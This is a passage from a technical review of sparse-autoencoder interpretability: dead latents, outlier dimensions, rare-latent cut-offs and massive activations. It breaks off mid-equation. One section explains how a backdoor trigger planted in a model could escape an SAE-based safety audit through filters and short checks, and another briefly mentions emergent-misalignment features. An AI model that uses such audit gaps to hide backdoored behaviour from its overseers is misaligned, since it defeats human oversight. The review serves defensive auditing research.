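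These methods mostly act on latents that are already dead. They don't explain why so many latents die on one model and hardly any on another.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but more than 70% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share of latents that died ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

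The team had expected unusual activations to disrupt training gradually. Instead, most of the latents in the worst cases were dead before training began. The reason lies in the value an encoder computes for a latent before ReLU or TopK decides whether it fires, called the pre-activation. At the start, the SAE's biases are zero and each latent i has a random encoder vector w_i of length one. If μ is the average activation over all tokens, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

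w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The shift, w_i · μ, is the same for every token, while the signal, w_i · (x − μ), depends on the token. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate gets a shift of about +10 from it and fires on every token. With a weight of −0.01, it gets a shift of about −10 and never fires. Only a latent with a weight very near zero on that coordinate can respond to what the token contains.

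Such coordinates are outlier dimensions, which can also distort measures of similarity between activations. The analysis does not require a single large coordinate, since only the overall length of μ matters. Simon and colleagues define the severity of the problem as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. A γ well below 1 means that activations vary a lot compared with their average, while a γ of 15 means that the average dominates.

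From γ one can estimate how many latents are dead at the start. Across randomly chosen latents, the shifts follow a normal distribution around zero, and their spread is γ times the typical spread of one latent's signal. Now check the SAE on N = 100,000 tokens. If a latent's signal is also normally distributed, its largest value in the sample will be about C = 4.26 standard deviations above zero. A latent whose shift is more negative than that will not fire on any of the tokens. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the share of such latents is

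P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C / γ)

The number of coordinates cancels out, so the formula applies to models of any width. As γ grows, the share approaches one half, because about half of all random vectors point away from the average.

TopK makes survival harder. A latent must reach the k largest pre-activations out of n on at least one token, so a positive value isn't enough. When γ is large, the shifts decide the ranking and nearly the same k latents win on every token. The bar then lies t_k standard deviations up the distribution of shifts, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), which gives

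P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C / γ)

For an untrained dictionary with γ = 15, k = 64 and n = 8,192, C/γ is 0.284, so about 39% of latents (Φ(−0.284)) never rise above zero. With TopK, t_k is 2.42, so about 98% (Φ(2.136)) never reach the top 64. The 98% includes the 39%, since a latent that never rises above zero cannot reach the top 64. This geometry leaves only about 134 of the 8,192 latents alive. It also makes them dense, because 64 latents fire on every token and each live latent must therefore fire on nearly half of all tokens on average.

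Simon and colleagues first tested the prediction on artificial activations whose γ they could set, and the share of dead latents always rose with γ. They then computed γ for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the layers by γ gives the same order as ranking them by their share of dead latents.

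The ReLU formula slightly overestimates the share of dead latents in some layers. In parts of ESM3, the signal is far from normally distributed, and its largest value is typically about 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3. These extreme values activate latents that the formula counts as dead. In the layers where the error was most visible, the true share of dead latents was 5–15% below the prediction.

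A few very long activation vectors also make γ look small, because they inflate σ more than μ. Since the length of a token's vector does not affect the ranking of latents on that token, the team rescaled every vector to a standard length before measuring γ. Without this step, the layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B tended to come out in reverse order, with a correlation of −0.61.

### Why training repairs the damage slowly

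In principle, training can remove the shift. The SAEs in this study subtract a learned bias vector from each activation before encoding it, and once the bias equals μ, no shift remains. At a γ of 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to μ within 200,000 training steps. At a γ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% after two million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

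The bias learns slowly partly because the gradient for an encoder weight grows with the size of the input, while the gradient for a bias does not. The live latents therefore learn to represent μ long before the bias does, which leaves little reconstruction error to push the bias in the right direction. When the team froze everything except the bias, it reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

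Latents that lost the TopK competition recover sooner. As the winning latents gradually become less active, the activation needed to enter the top k falls, and other latents begin to fire. But the same adjustment pushes some live latents below zero, where ReLU zeroes them and they die. AuxK helps by giving the losing latents a gradient and keeping them above zero. It doesn't make the bias learn faster, and it gives no gradient to latents already below zero, which explains why it worked well at moderate γ and did little at high γ.

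Whether dead latents recover also depends on the absolute size of the average activation. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents were dead at the start in each. But the average activation is about 160 times longer in AlphaFold3, and after the same amount of training, 98% of its latents were still dead, compared with 83% in ESM3.

### Subtracting the average

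If the shift kills latents, removing it should keep them alive. Simon and colleagues removed it by setting the bias, before training, to the centre of the activations, which has the same effect as subtracting the average from every activation. Gao and colleagues had already used this technique, called mean-centring, remarking briefly that it helps training, while other groups had left it out.

At the start of training, mean-centring reduced the share of dead latents from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It made little difference on GPT-2, as expected from that model's low γ. By the end of a full training run on layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without any countermeasure and about 25% with AuxK. With mean-centring, the share stayed near zero throughout.

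The revived latents were also useful. The team counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one closely matching latent in ESM3. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents covered 73. A mean-centred SAE of the same size covered 127, and one with only 2,048 latents covered 100. Someone looking through the ordinary SAE's dictionary could therefore have concluded that ESM3 does not represent dozens of concepts that an SAE covers when its bias starts at a different value.

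How researchers compute the centre of the activations can matter as much as whether they subtract it. In one layer of DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at the start without centring. Subtracting the ordinary average raised this to 92%, because a few tokens with extremely long vectors had pulled the average away from the typical token. Subtracting the geometric median instead left no latents dead. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, and a few extreme tokens can barely move it.

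Mean-centring helped less in the genome model Evo1, where it lowered the initial share of dead latents only from 96% to 73%. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations account for 99% of the variance, so TopK always selects the few latents that line up with those directions. Rescaling all directions to equal variance eliminated the remaining dead latents.

A dictionary can have few dead latents and still be poor. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, mean-centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents fired on each token when the target was 64. Rescaling every activation to a standard length, another common preprocessing step, cut the dead share on ESM3 to about 20%, but the resulting SAE covered fewer biological concepts than one trained without rescaling.

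In these experiments, the share of dead latents fell from 98% to under 5% while the model and its activations stayed the same, which makes dead latents one of the clearest cases of a missing signal caused by the tool. A latent that was dead from the start still has much of its random initial direction, so its failure to fire is not evidence that the model lacks some concept.

The analysis explains less about the 65% of latents that were dead in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model for which they ran full training, but those dictionaries used TopK and had 8,192 latents. The Sonnet dictionary had 34 million latents and an L1 penalty, so it could have lost latents in other ways. In further tests, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of latents during training, although all of them started alive, and very high learning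 rates had a similar effect. A dictionary that large also has many more latents that fire only rarely.

### A cluster of latents that almost never fired

In early work on SAEs, Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* found no dead latents in an SAE, but more than half of its latents fired on less than one token in 10,000. These rare latents had almost identical encoder vectors, and 95% of them fired together on one input. The shared direction appeared again with different random seeds. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the model, but he could not work out what it meant.

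Anthropic later offered a less interesting explanation for why all the failed latents had similar encoder vectors, even though their decoder vectors looked random. The SAE read the neurons of an MLP block after subtracting a bias. A few of these neurons were only weakly active on any text, so after the subtraction they gave the encoder a nearly constant input. A weight on a constant input works like an offset. The L1 penalty kept pushing down the activity of the failed latents, partly by building up negative offsets through their weights on these neurons. Because the failed latents built up these weights on the same few neurons, their encoder vectors became similar.

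On this account, the direction recurs because the same neurons are weakly active in every run, and the latents are failures of training. Recurrence across seeds is therefore weaker evidence that a latent is meaningful than it seems, unless the decoder directions also recur. Anthropic presented the account as a hypothesis and confirmed some of its implications on larger models.

### Cut-offs for rare latents

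After training, researchers often remove or skip latents that fire too rarely. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pruned the dictionaries they had trained on GPT-2, dropping any latent that fired on fewer than one token in a million, never exceeded an activation of 1, or had a direction vector shorter than 0.99. They found that the rarest latents often responded to specific tokens in specific contexts, and judged these latents too trivial to help explain the activations.

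In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They needed 15 activating examples per latent to generate the similar texts, so they skipped any latent with fewer than 15 in a sample of two million tokens. They also skipped latents that often stopped firing when an example was shortened to a few words around the active token.

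| Source | Rule | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, Gao and colleagues | No firing in 10 million tokens | Count a latent as dead |
| Anthropic, January 2024 | No firing for 2 million tokens | Apply ghost gradients |
| Simon and colleagues | No firing on 100,000 held-out examples | Count a latent as dead |
| Ge and colleagues | Fires on less than 1 token in a million | Remove it from the dictionary |
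| Tian and colleagues | Fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens | Leave it out of the study |

Filters like these can remove most of a dictionary. Tian and colleagues' two criteria excluded 51% of latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 79% in those with a million. For their main analysis, they drew 10,000 latents from one of the largest SAEs, and 2,061 passed the filter. They noted that the filter may favour simpler latents. Their results therefore describe only the fifth of latents that fire fairly often and need little context.

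Their findings also show that a latent may fire rarely because the SAE catches only some instances of a common concept, not because the concept is rare. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts that should have activated them. Human judges could not distinguish most of the texts that failed to activate a latent from its real examples. On average, latents in wider SAEs responded less reliably.

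### How easily a check misses a rare latent

If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, and each token is an independent chance, the probability that it stays silent on N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens has p = 10⁻⁷. If a researcher checks 10 million tokens, pN is 1, so the latent has a 37% chance of never firing and being counted as dead. Reducing that chance to 5% requires checking about 30 million tokens. A latent that never fires in 10 million tokens could still have a firing rate of about once in 3 million.

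Related tokens cluster in real text, which makes a sample more likely to miss a rare latent. Suppose a latent fires ten times in every article about a certain village and nowhere else. If it averages one firing per 10 million tokens, such an article appears only once per 100 million tokens on average, so a sample of 10 million tokens has about a 90% chance of containing none.

This hardly matters for the small dictionaries of Simon and colleagues, because the number of dead latents levelled off after about 100,000 examples, leaving few in the uncertain range. It matters more for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues compared how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in a sample resembling the SAE's training data with whether the dictionary had a latent for them. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency exceeded a threshold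 slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, the threshold is a little under one in 12 million tokens, about the rate at which a check on 10 million tokens becomes unreliable. Some of the 65% may therefore be rare rather than dead, and running the SAE on much more text would show how many.

The same relationship implies that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents before one could expect a dedicated latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The reconstruction may still represent the missing boroughs through combinations of broader latents, just as "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City. The missing boroughs may also end up in the reconstruction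 error.

Chris Olah of Anthropic called such rare features a possible "dark matter" of neural networks. The company's SAEs had found latents for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude's knowledge also covered individual coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated from this that there were at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. The rare features could be the great majority, and it may be impossible to extract them one by one. Olah also considered them less important because they come up so rarely.

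### Rarely triggered behaviour

In a safety audit, how often a latent fires is a poor guide to its importance. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase that someone planted during training. The trigger may be absent from ordinary text, yet the behaviour it sets off may be the most important thing for an auditor to find.

An audit based on SAEs could miss such a trigger at several points. If the SAE's training text never contains the trigger, nothing in training would lead the SAE to form a latent for it. If the trigger appears once in 10 million tokens, a latent may form, but a check on 10 million tokens has at least a 37% chance of missing it. Even if the latent passes that check, Ge and colleagues' cut-off of one in a million would remove it. None of these steps depends on how strongly the latent would affect the output when the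 trigger appeared.

One remedy is to train the SAE on more relevant text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) argues that SAEs trained on general text learn the concepts that are frequent there and can miss rare ones in a particular domain, so it proposes training specialised SAEs. This helps an auditor who knows which domain to study, but a hidden trigger is harder to find because the auditor does not know what text to collect.

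There is little direct evidence about this danger. The frequency results for Claude 3 Sonnet concern harmless nouns, and none of the studies described above planted a trigger in a model and then checked whether the usual cut-offs removed the latent that responded to it. Researchers could run that experiment by training SAEs on text that contains a known trigger at several rates, then recording the rates at which a dedicated latent forms and the rates at which it survives the filters.

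Until then, the main reason to keep rare latents in an audit is that they add little work, since a latent that doesn't fire on ordinary text gives a reader nothing to examine until it does. If a latent listed as dead fires on a suspicious prompt, it deserves a closer look, though it may only be a badly trained latent reacting to unusual input.

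## Dimensions with outsized values

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the activation vector that is far larger than the others on most or all tokens. It is part of the model, not the SAE. Researchers remove or shrink such coordinates mainly because they distort measurements, but this distortion is weak evidence about whether the model needs them.

### How one coordinate dominates a measurement

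Researchers often compare two activations u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose each vector has 768 coordinates, as in the small versions of GPT-2 and BERT. The first coordinate is always 100, and each of the other 767 is +1 or −1 at random. For any two vectors, the first coordinate adds 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the dot product. The other products mostly cancel, leaving about 28 in either direction. Every vector has a squared norm of 10,000 + 767 = 10,767, so the cosine is close to 10,000/10,767, or 0.93. Without the first coordinate, it would be close to 0. Even two vectors that disagree on all 767 small coordinates have a cosine of 0.86.

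A fixed coordinate adds the same amount to every pair's similarity, so it leaves the order of the pairs intact. A large coordinate that varies does more harm. Suppose it is 50 on half of the tokens and 150 on the other half. Its variance is 2,500, while each of the other 767 coordinates has a variance of 1, so it accounts for 77% of the total. Subtracting the average turns it into −50 or +50. The cosine of two random vectors is then about 0.77 if their large coordinates agree and −0.77 if they don't, almost regardless of the other coordinates. Also dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation turns the large one into −1 or +1, so it counts as much as any other.

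The same imbalance inflates the scores of SAEs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. They trace this to massive activations, which often occur only on the first token. Leaving out the first position lowered the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed it in Qwen 2.5 7B, where it stayed at 99.7%.

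If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the unexplained share of the total is

U_total = w · U_dominant + (1 − w) · U_rest

where U_dominant and U_rest are the unexplained shares along that direction and everywhere else. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, and a w close to 1 makes the second term tiny too. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

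### Rogue dimensions and word similarity

By 2021, researchers had noticed that any two words looked almost identical by cosine similarity in the last layer of GPT-2. Cosine similarities in the late layers of language models also hardly matched human judgements of which words are alike. One explanation was that late layers lose general word meaning as they specialise in the training task.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, can supply most of the average cosine similarity between token representations. They split the cosine between two representations u and v into the contribution of each coordinate, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and one coordinate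 supplied 99.6% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied 97%.

The rogue dimensions also determined which pairs looked similar. After the team removed one dimension from the last layer of XLNet, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones.

In all four models, the rogue dimensions were particularly sensitive to full stops, to position 0 (the first place in the input), or to both. In layers 2–11 of GPT-2, two tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A researcher using cosine similarity to study meaning was therefore largely measuring punctuation and position.

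To correct for this, the team standardised the activations:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Here μ_i and σ_i are the average and standard deviation of coordinate i over many tokens. The team then compared the similarities with human ratings of word pairs from four datasets. Standardising improved the match in almost every layer; the exceptions were early layers of BERT. Late layers now did about as well as middle ones, so they had kept the information about word meaning all along.

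Subtracting only the average did not fix the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary greatly. Removing the top seven principal components generally helped, but the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still matched poorly.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated similarity barely changed those probabilities. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT.

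### Damage from removing outlier dimensions

BERT depends heavily on two of its coordinates, 308 and 381. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated an earlier finding by Kovaleva and colleagues by setting these coordinates to zero at the output of every layer, which changes 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters. They measured the effect on copies of BERT that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on particular language tasks.

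| Coordinates removed | Accuracy on MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Score on CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 56.9 |
| Two at random | 84.5 | 56.4 |
| 308 | 81.4 | 47.3 |
| 381 | 73.2 | 33.8 |
| 308 and 381 | 58.4 | 15.9 |

This is compatible with the small effects in GPT-2 and XLNet, because Puccetti and colleagues studied a different model and removed the coordinates from all layers at once. They also counted a large coordinate as an outlier dimension only if removing it did at least five times as much damage as removing others, so their outlier dimensions are harmful to remove partly by definition. In another training run of BERT, coordinate 674 was large enough to qualify, but removing it alone had little effect.

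The damage also depends on when the coordinates are removed. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT recovers fully if they are removed before fine-tuning, so it can learn the task without them even though the finished model relies on them.

Puccetti and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia text, the size of each of the two coordinates correlated with how often the current token appears in BERT's training data, far more strongly than for random coordinates. For coordinate 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4–6, where removing it also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strongest in early layers, but removing the coordinate hurt BERT's guesses of masked words most in the last layers, so frequency explains coordinate 308 less well than coordinate 381.

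Removing both coordinates made BERT guess common words more often and rare words less often. It also erased a pattern in which many tokens attend to punctuation and special tokens, so some of the damage may result from this change in attention.

Word frequency cannot be the only cause of outlier dimensions, because a vision transformer has them too. Removing two of them lowered the model's accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 image categories, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% on a task with ten.

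### Reading a model's answer from one coordinate

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, asked whether an outlier dimension can hold the answer to a task. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers each. For every model and task, they took the coordinate with the highest variance, ρ, and classified sentences by a single threshold:

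answer = 1 if x_ρ > μ_ρ + ε, otherwise 0

They estimated the average μ_ρ from 500 training sentences. Then they tried values of ε from −50 to 50, with the inequality in each direction, and kept the rule that worked best on the training data.

In GPT-2, the threshold averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On the sentiment task SST-2, the two differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. In RoBERTa, average accuracy fell from 88.2% with the full model to 71.2% with the threshold. In Pythia-410M, accuracy did not drop on one task but fell from 71.9% to 47.7% on another.

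The threshold is a very simple probe, so its success does not show that the model uses that coordinate to produce its answer. Other coordinates also encoded the answer. On the task QNLI, a threshold on BERT's largest outlier dimension did poorly, but one on its fifth largest came within 1% of the full model's performance. The models were also fine-tuned, which may have encoded the answer in coordinates that already varied a lot. Still, someone who deletes outlier dimensions before studying such a classifier may remove information that predicts nearly all of its decisions.

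### What outlier dimensions do in newer language models

In several newer models, outlier dimensions in the last layer favor the prediction of common words by default. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand.

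The team had the models predict the next word of 50,000 passages. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen 2.5 14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. When the team instead kept only the outlier dimensions, OLMo 2 13B predicted "the" for 21,532 of the passages.

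In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about as much to the scores of favoured words such as "the" as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. They raise the score of "the" by a similar amount even when the model predicts "States", but in those cases the other coordinates outweigh them. Favouring "the" is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" alone were the right answer for 7.5% of the passages.

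Only five of the eight models fit this account. OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B lost less than half a point without their outlier dimensions. Stable LM 2 12B lost 19 points, but its outlier dimensions did not clearly favour any word. The effect is also the opposite of the one in BERT, which guessed common words more often after the outlier dimensions were removed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference.

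Outlier dimensions in earlier layers may serve a different function. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found coordinates that are large on nearly all tokens in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. They argue that these coordinates control the size of all the others through normalisation, much as some dense latents change Gemma 2's confidence.

In the example with 768 coordinates, RMSNorm multiplies the vector by 0.27 when the large coordinate is 100 and by 0.14 when it is 200, so doubling that coordinate roughly halves the other 767. The large coordinate itself comes out at about 27 in both cases. But normalisation layers usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, this scale was as low as 0.004 for the outlier dimension and near 1 for most others. A scale of 0.004 would reduce 27 to about 0.1,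 so the next block would receive almost none of the outlier's own value, even though the outlier had shrunk all the other coordinates.

To test whether models need this, the team trained models with 2 billion parameters and capped their activations. With a cap of 100, training failed. The uncapped model also had massive activations, so the team repeated the test on a version whose attention blocks have a gate that reduces them. In this version, a cap of 10 raised the loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. The team then added a small gate after each normalisation step so that the model could rescale explicitly. The largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430 without any cap, and the loss improved to 1.951. This suggests that the outlier dimensions serve a useful function, which another component can perform instead. Qiu and colleagues do not know why models benefit from such rescaling.

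### Where outlier dimensions come from

In principle, no coordinate of the residual stream should be special, because rotating all activations and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's output unchanged. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) used such rotations to remove outliers from Llama 2 models so that their activations could be stored in 4 bits.

A suitable rotation of the example would spread the value of 100 over all 768 coordinates, at about 3.6 each, so no coordinate would stand out. Any two vectors would still have a cosine near 0.93, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. An outlier dimension is therefore a dominant direction that lines up with a single coordinate, and both the dominance and the alignment need explaining.

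The alignment requires a privileged basis, meaning something in the model or its training treats coordinates individually. The learned scales in normalisation layers do this, and so does Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) compared versions of GPT-2 trained with different algorithms by their kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and about 660 for one vector from the example. The GPT-2 models had a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the similar RMSProp, and about 3 with plain gradient descent (SGD), which does not adjust the step size for each parameter. The SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, so weaker training could account for some of the difference.

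The size of the outliers seems to come largely from the MLP blocks. In many current models, these blocks use SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the same input. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) explains that long training with weight decay can align the two projections, so that their product grows with the square of the input. When Qiu and colleagues replaced one factor with a bounded function, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 1,300, and the loss rose slightly.

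Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, showed that training can avoid outlier dimensions. They made three changes:

- They replaced Adam with Muon, which does not scale each parameter's step separately, for everything except the embeddings.
- They gave each normalisation layer one learned scale for all coordinates.
- They added learned matrices next to the input and output embeddings to spread large values over many coordinates.

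In trial runs on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon alone. Adding one of the other two changes to Muon lowered it to 67 or 703, depending on the change, and adding both lowered it to 0.04. Average benchmark scores were nearly the same with and without the changes, at 41.4 and 41.5. The team then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and no outliers formed. After compression to 4 bits, this model scored 35.7 and a model trained with Adam scored 26.5.

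*μnit Scaling* (2025) also reports models with 1 to 13 billion parameters that have no outsized values in the inputs to their blocks. *TWEO* adds a term to the training loss that reduces the largest values from over 10,000 to below 20.

Outlier dimensions are thus avoidable, but a model without them may still have a dominant direction. Kurtosis depends on the choice of coordinates, and a direction spread evenly over many of them would barely affect it. A normalisation layer with one scale responds only to the length of the vector, so a spread-out direction could control the size of the other components as well as an outlier dimension could. Park and colleagues measured individual coordinates, so their results don't rule out such a direction.

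### Rescaling and deleting

Researchers now have several ways to keep a large coordinate from dominating their results. The table shows each one applied to the version of the example in which the coordinate is either 50 or 150.

| Treatment | The large coordinate afterwards | Is the original activation recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average | −50 or +50 | Yes |
| Standardise | −1 or +1 | Yes, from the stored averages and standard deviations |
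| Rotate | Spread over all coordinates | Yes, by rotating back |
| Record after normalisation, with a learned scale of 0.004 | About 0.1 | No, because the vector's length is lost |
| Set aside, then add back to the SAE's output | Absent from what the SAE sees | Yes, apart from the SAE's own error |
| Set to zero | 0 | No |

Standardising keeps all the information, but it changes how much each coordinate counts. A coordinate that varies by 0.01 for no useful reason gets the same weight as one that varies by 10. Standardising is better suited to comparing word meanings than to studying what most influences the model's computation.

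OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* reports that about 80% of the latents in SAEs for Bird-MAE, a transformer for birdsong, were dead from the start of training. Simon and colleagues showed that outlier dimensions can cause this by shifting every latent's input. The cause here was coordinate 296, which ranged from about 2,500 to 4,600 while most others stayed within 10 of zero. Recording activations after the normalisation step before each MLP block fixed the problem, because the learned scale for coordinate 296 is close to zero.

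The recorded vector is what the MLP block receives, so this is a reasonable choice for studying that block. This choice hides the outlier's own value but keeps its effect on the other coordinates, which in the example are ±0.48 when the large coordinate is 50 and ±0.18 when it is 150. An SAE trained on these vectors can represent the change in size, but not the coordinate that caused it.

Delisle and Tan instead remove the dominant direction before passing the activation to the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. They ranked latents by how much the model degraded without them. With ordinary training on the affected models, 4–39.5% of the top 50 latents had a match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 73–99.5% when they removed the direction first. Inserting the new SAEs into the model also degraded it up to 44% less than inserting ordinary ones. Deleting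 the direction without adding it back would give the SAE the same input, but the model would lose whatever the direction does. Adding it back preserves that function, though the SAE's latents no longer describe it.

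## Extreme activations and attention sinks at the first token

The first token of a text often has massive activations, which are thousands of times larger than its other activations. It also often acts as an attention sink, receiving far more attention than its meaning justifies. Massive activations are distinct from outlier dimensions. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which contained massive activations.

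Researchers often leave the first token out of their data. This loses little information about the text, because later tokens cannot affect the first token's activations. But the model may still depend on that token, and other sinks occur later in the text, where they could carry information.

### Which tokens researchers leave out

Lieberum and colleagues excluded start markers, end markers and padding when training and scoring the Gemma Scope SAEs, including when counting how often each latent fires. For the SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they placed the fixed prefix that opens a user's turn before each document. They excluded this prefix from training too, because its tokens have much larger norms than other tokens and are the same in every document.

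In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues masked the same three kinds of token when they computed reconstruction scores and firing frequencies. They describe only how their training differed from that of the first release, and they mention no change to the rule for collecting activations. Other researchers drop any vector with an outlying norm, wherever it occurs.

A study can also miss the first token by examining only a later position. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* looks for latents behind emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. The researchers compared average activations before and after this training at the last token before the model's reply. They studied the 200 latents, out of 131,072, that best matched the difference. One of these latents fires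 just before discriminatory content. The researchers think they probably found it because they chose a position where latents for what the model is about to write should be strongest.

The argument from identical tokens is particularly strong for the start marker. Since the first token attends only to itself, a marker that begins every text has the same vector in every text at any given layer. A million copies of that vector give an SAE no more information than one copy. The same holds for every token of a fixed prefix at the start of a text.

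The argument from norms is that very long activation vectors distort SAE training. Suppose one token in each 1,024-token text has a norm of 1,500 and the others have a norm of 40. The long vector then supplies about 58% of the total squared norm. If the researcher divides all activations by one number to make the average squared norm 1, as in Gemma Scope, each ordinary token has a squared norm of about 0.42. Errors on ordinary tokens then count less than half as much as they would without the long vector, while the penalty for active latents stays the same. The SAE would therefore use fewer latents to describe ordinary text and would describe it less accurately.

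An SAE trained on sequences that include the start marker may need few latents for it. *BatchTopK* describes an SAE that can vary the number of latents it uses per token. On sequences of 128 tokens, about one token in 128 used unusually few latents, and the researchers suspect that these were the start markers. An ordinary TopK SAE would have used 32 latents on every token, including these.

Dropping the start marker does not remove all massive activations, however. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models by where these values occur:

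- In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, they occur only on the first token.
- In Llama 2 7B, they also occur on the first full stop or newline.
- In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, they also occur on other delimiters and on some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

A filter on norms would catch all of these tokens, but it would also discard whatever else the model stores there.

Special tokens in the middle of a conversation are riskier to discard than a start marker, because they follow text and can carry information about it. Li, Ye and colleagues found in *Breaking the Block* that changing the activations of special tokens through an SAE can improve a chat model's output. An SAE trained without special tokens is poorly suited to such an experiment.

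### How a massive activation becomes a sink

Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced such values through several Llama and Qwen models, from the block that creates them to the block that removes them.

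The process starts in the first few attention blocks. The first token can attend only to itself, so for that token the attention block reduces to one linear map that is the same for every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction, s. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines can reach the same direction because, in early layers, many heads at these tokens also attend mostly to the token itself.

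An early MLP block then amplifies that direction. In these models the block computes

MLP(h) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h )

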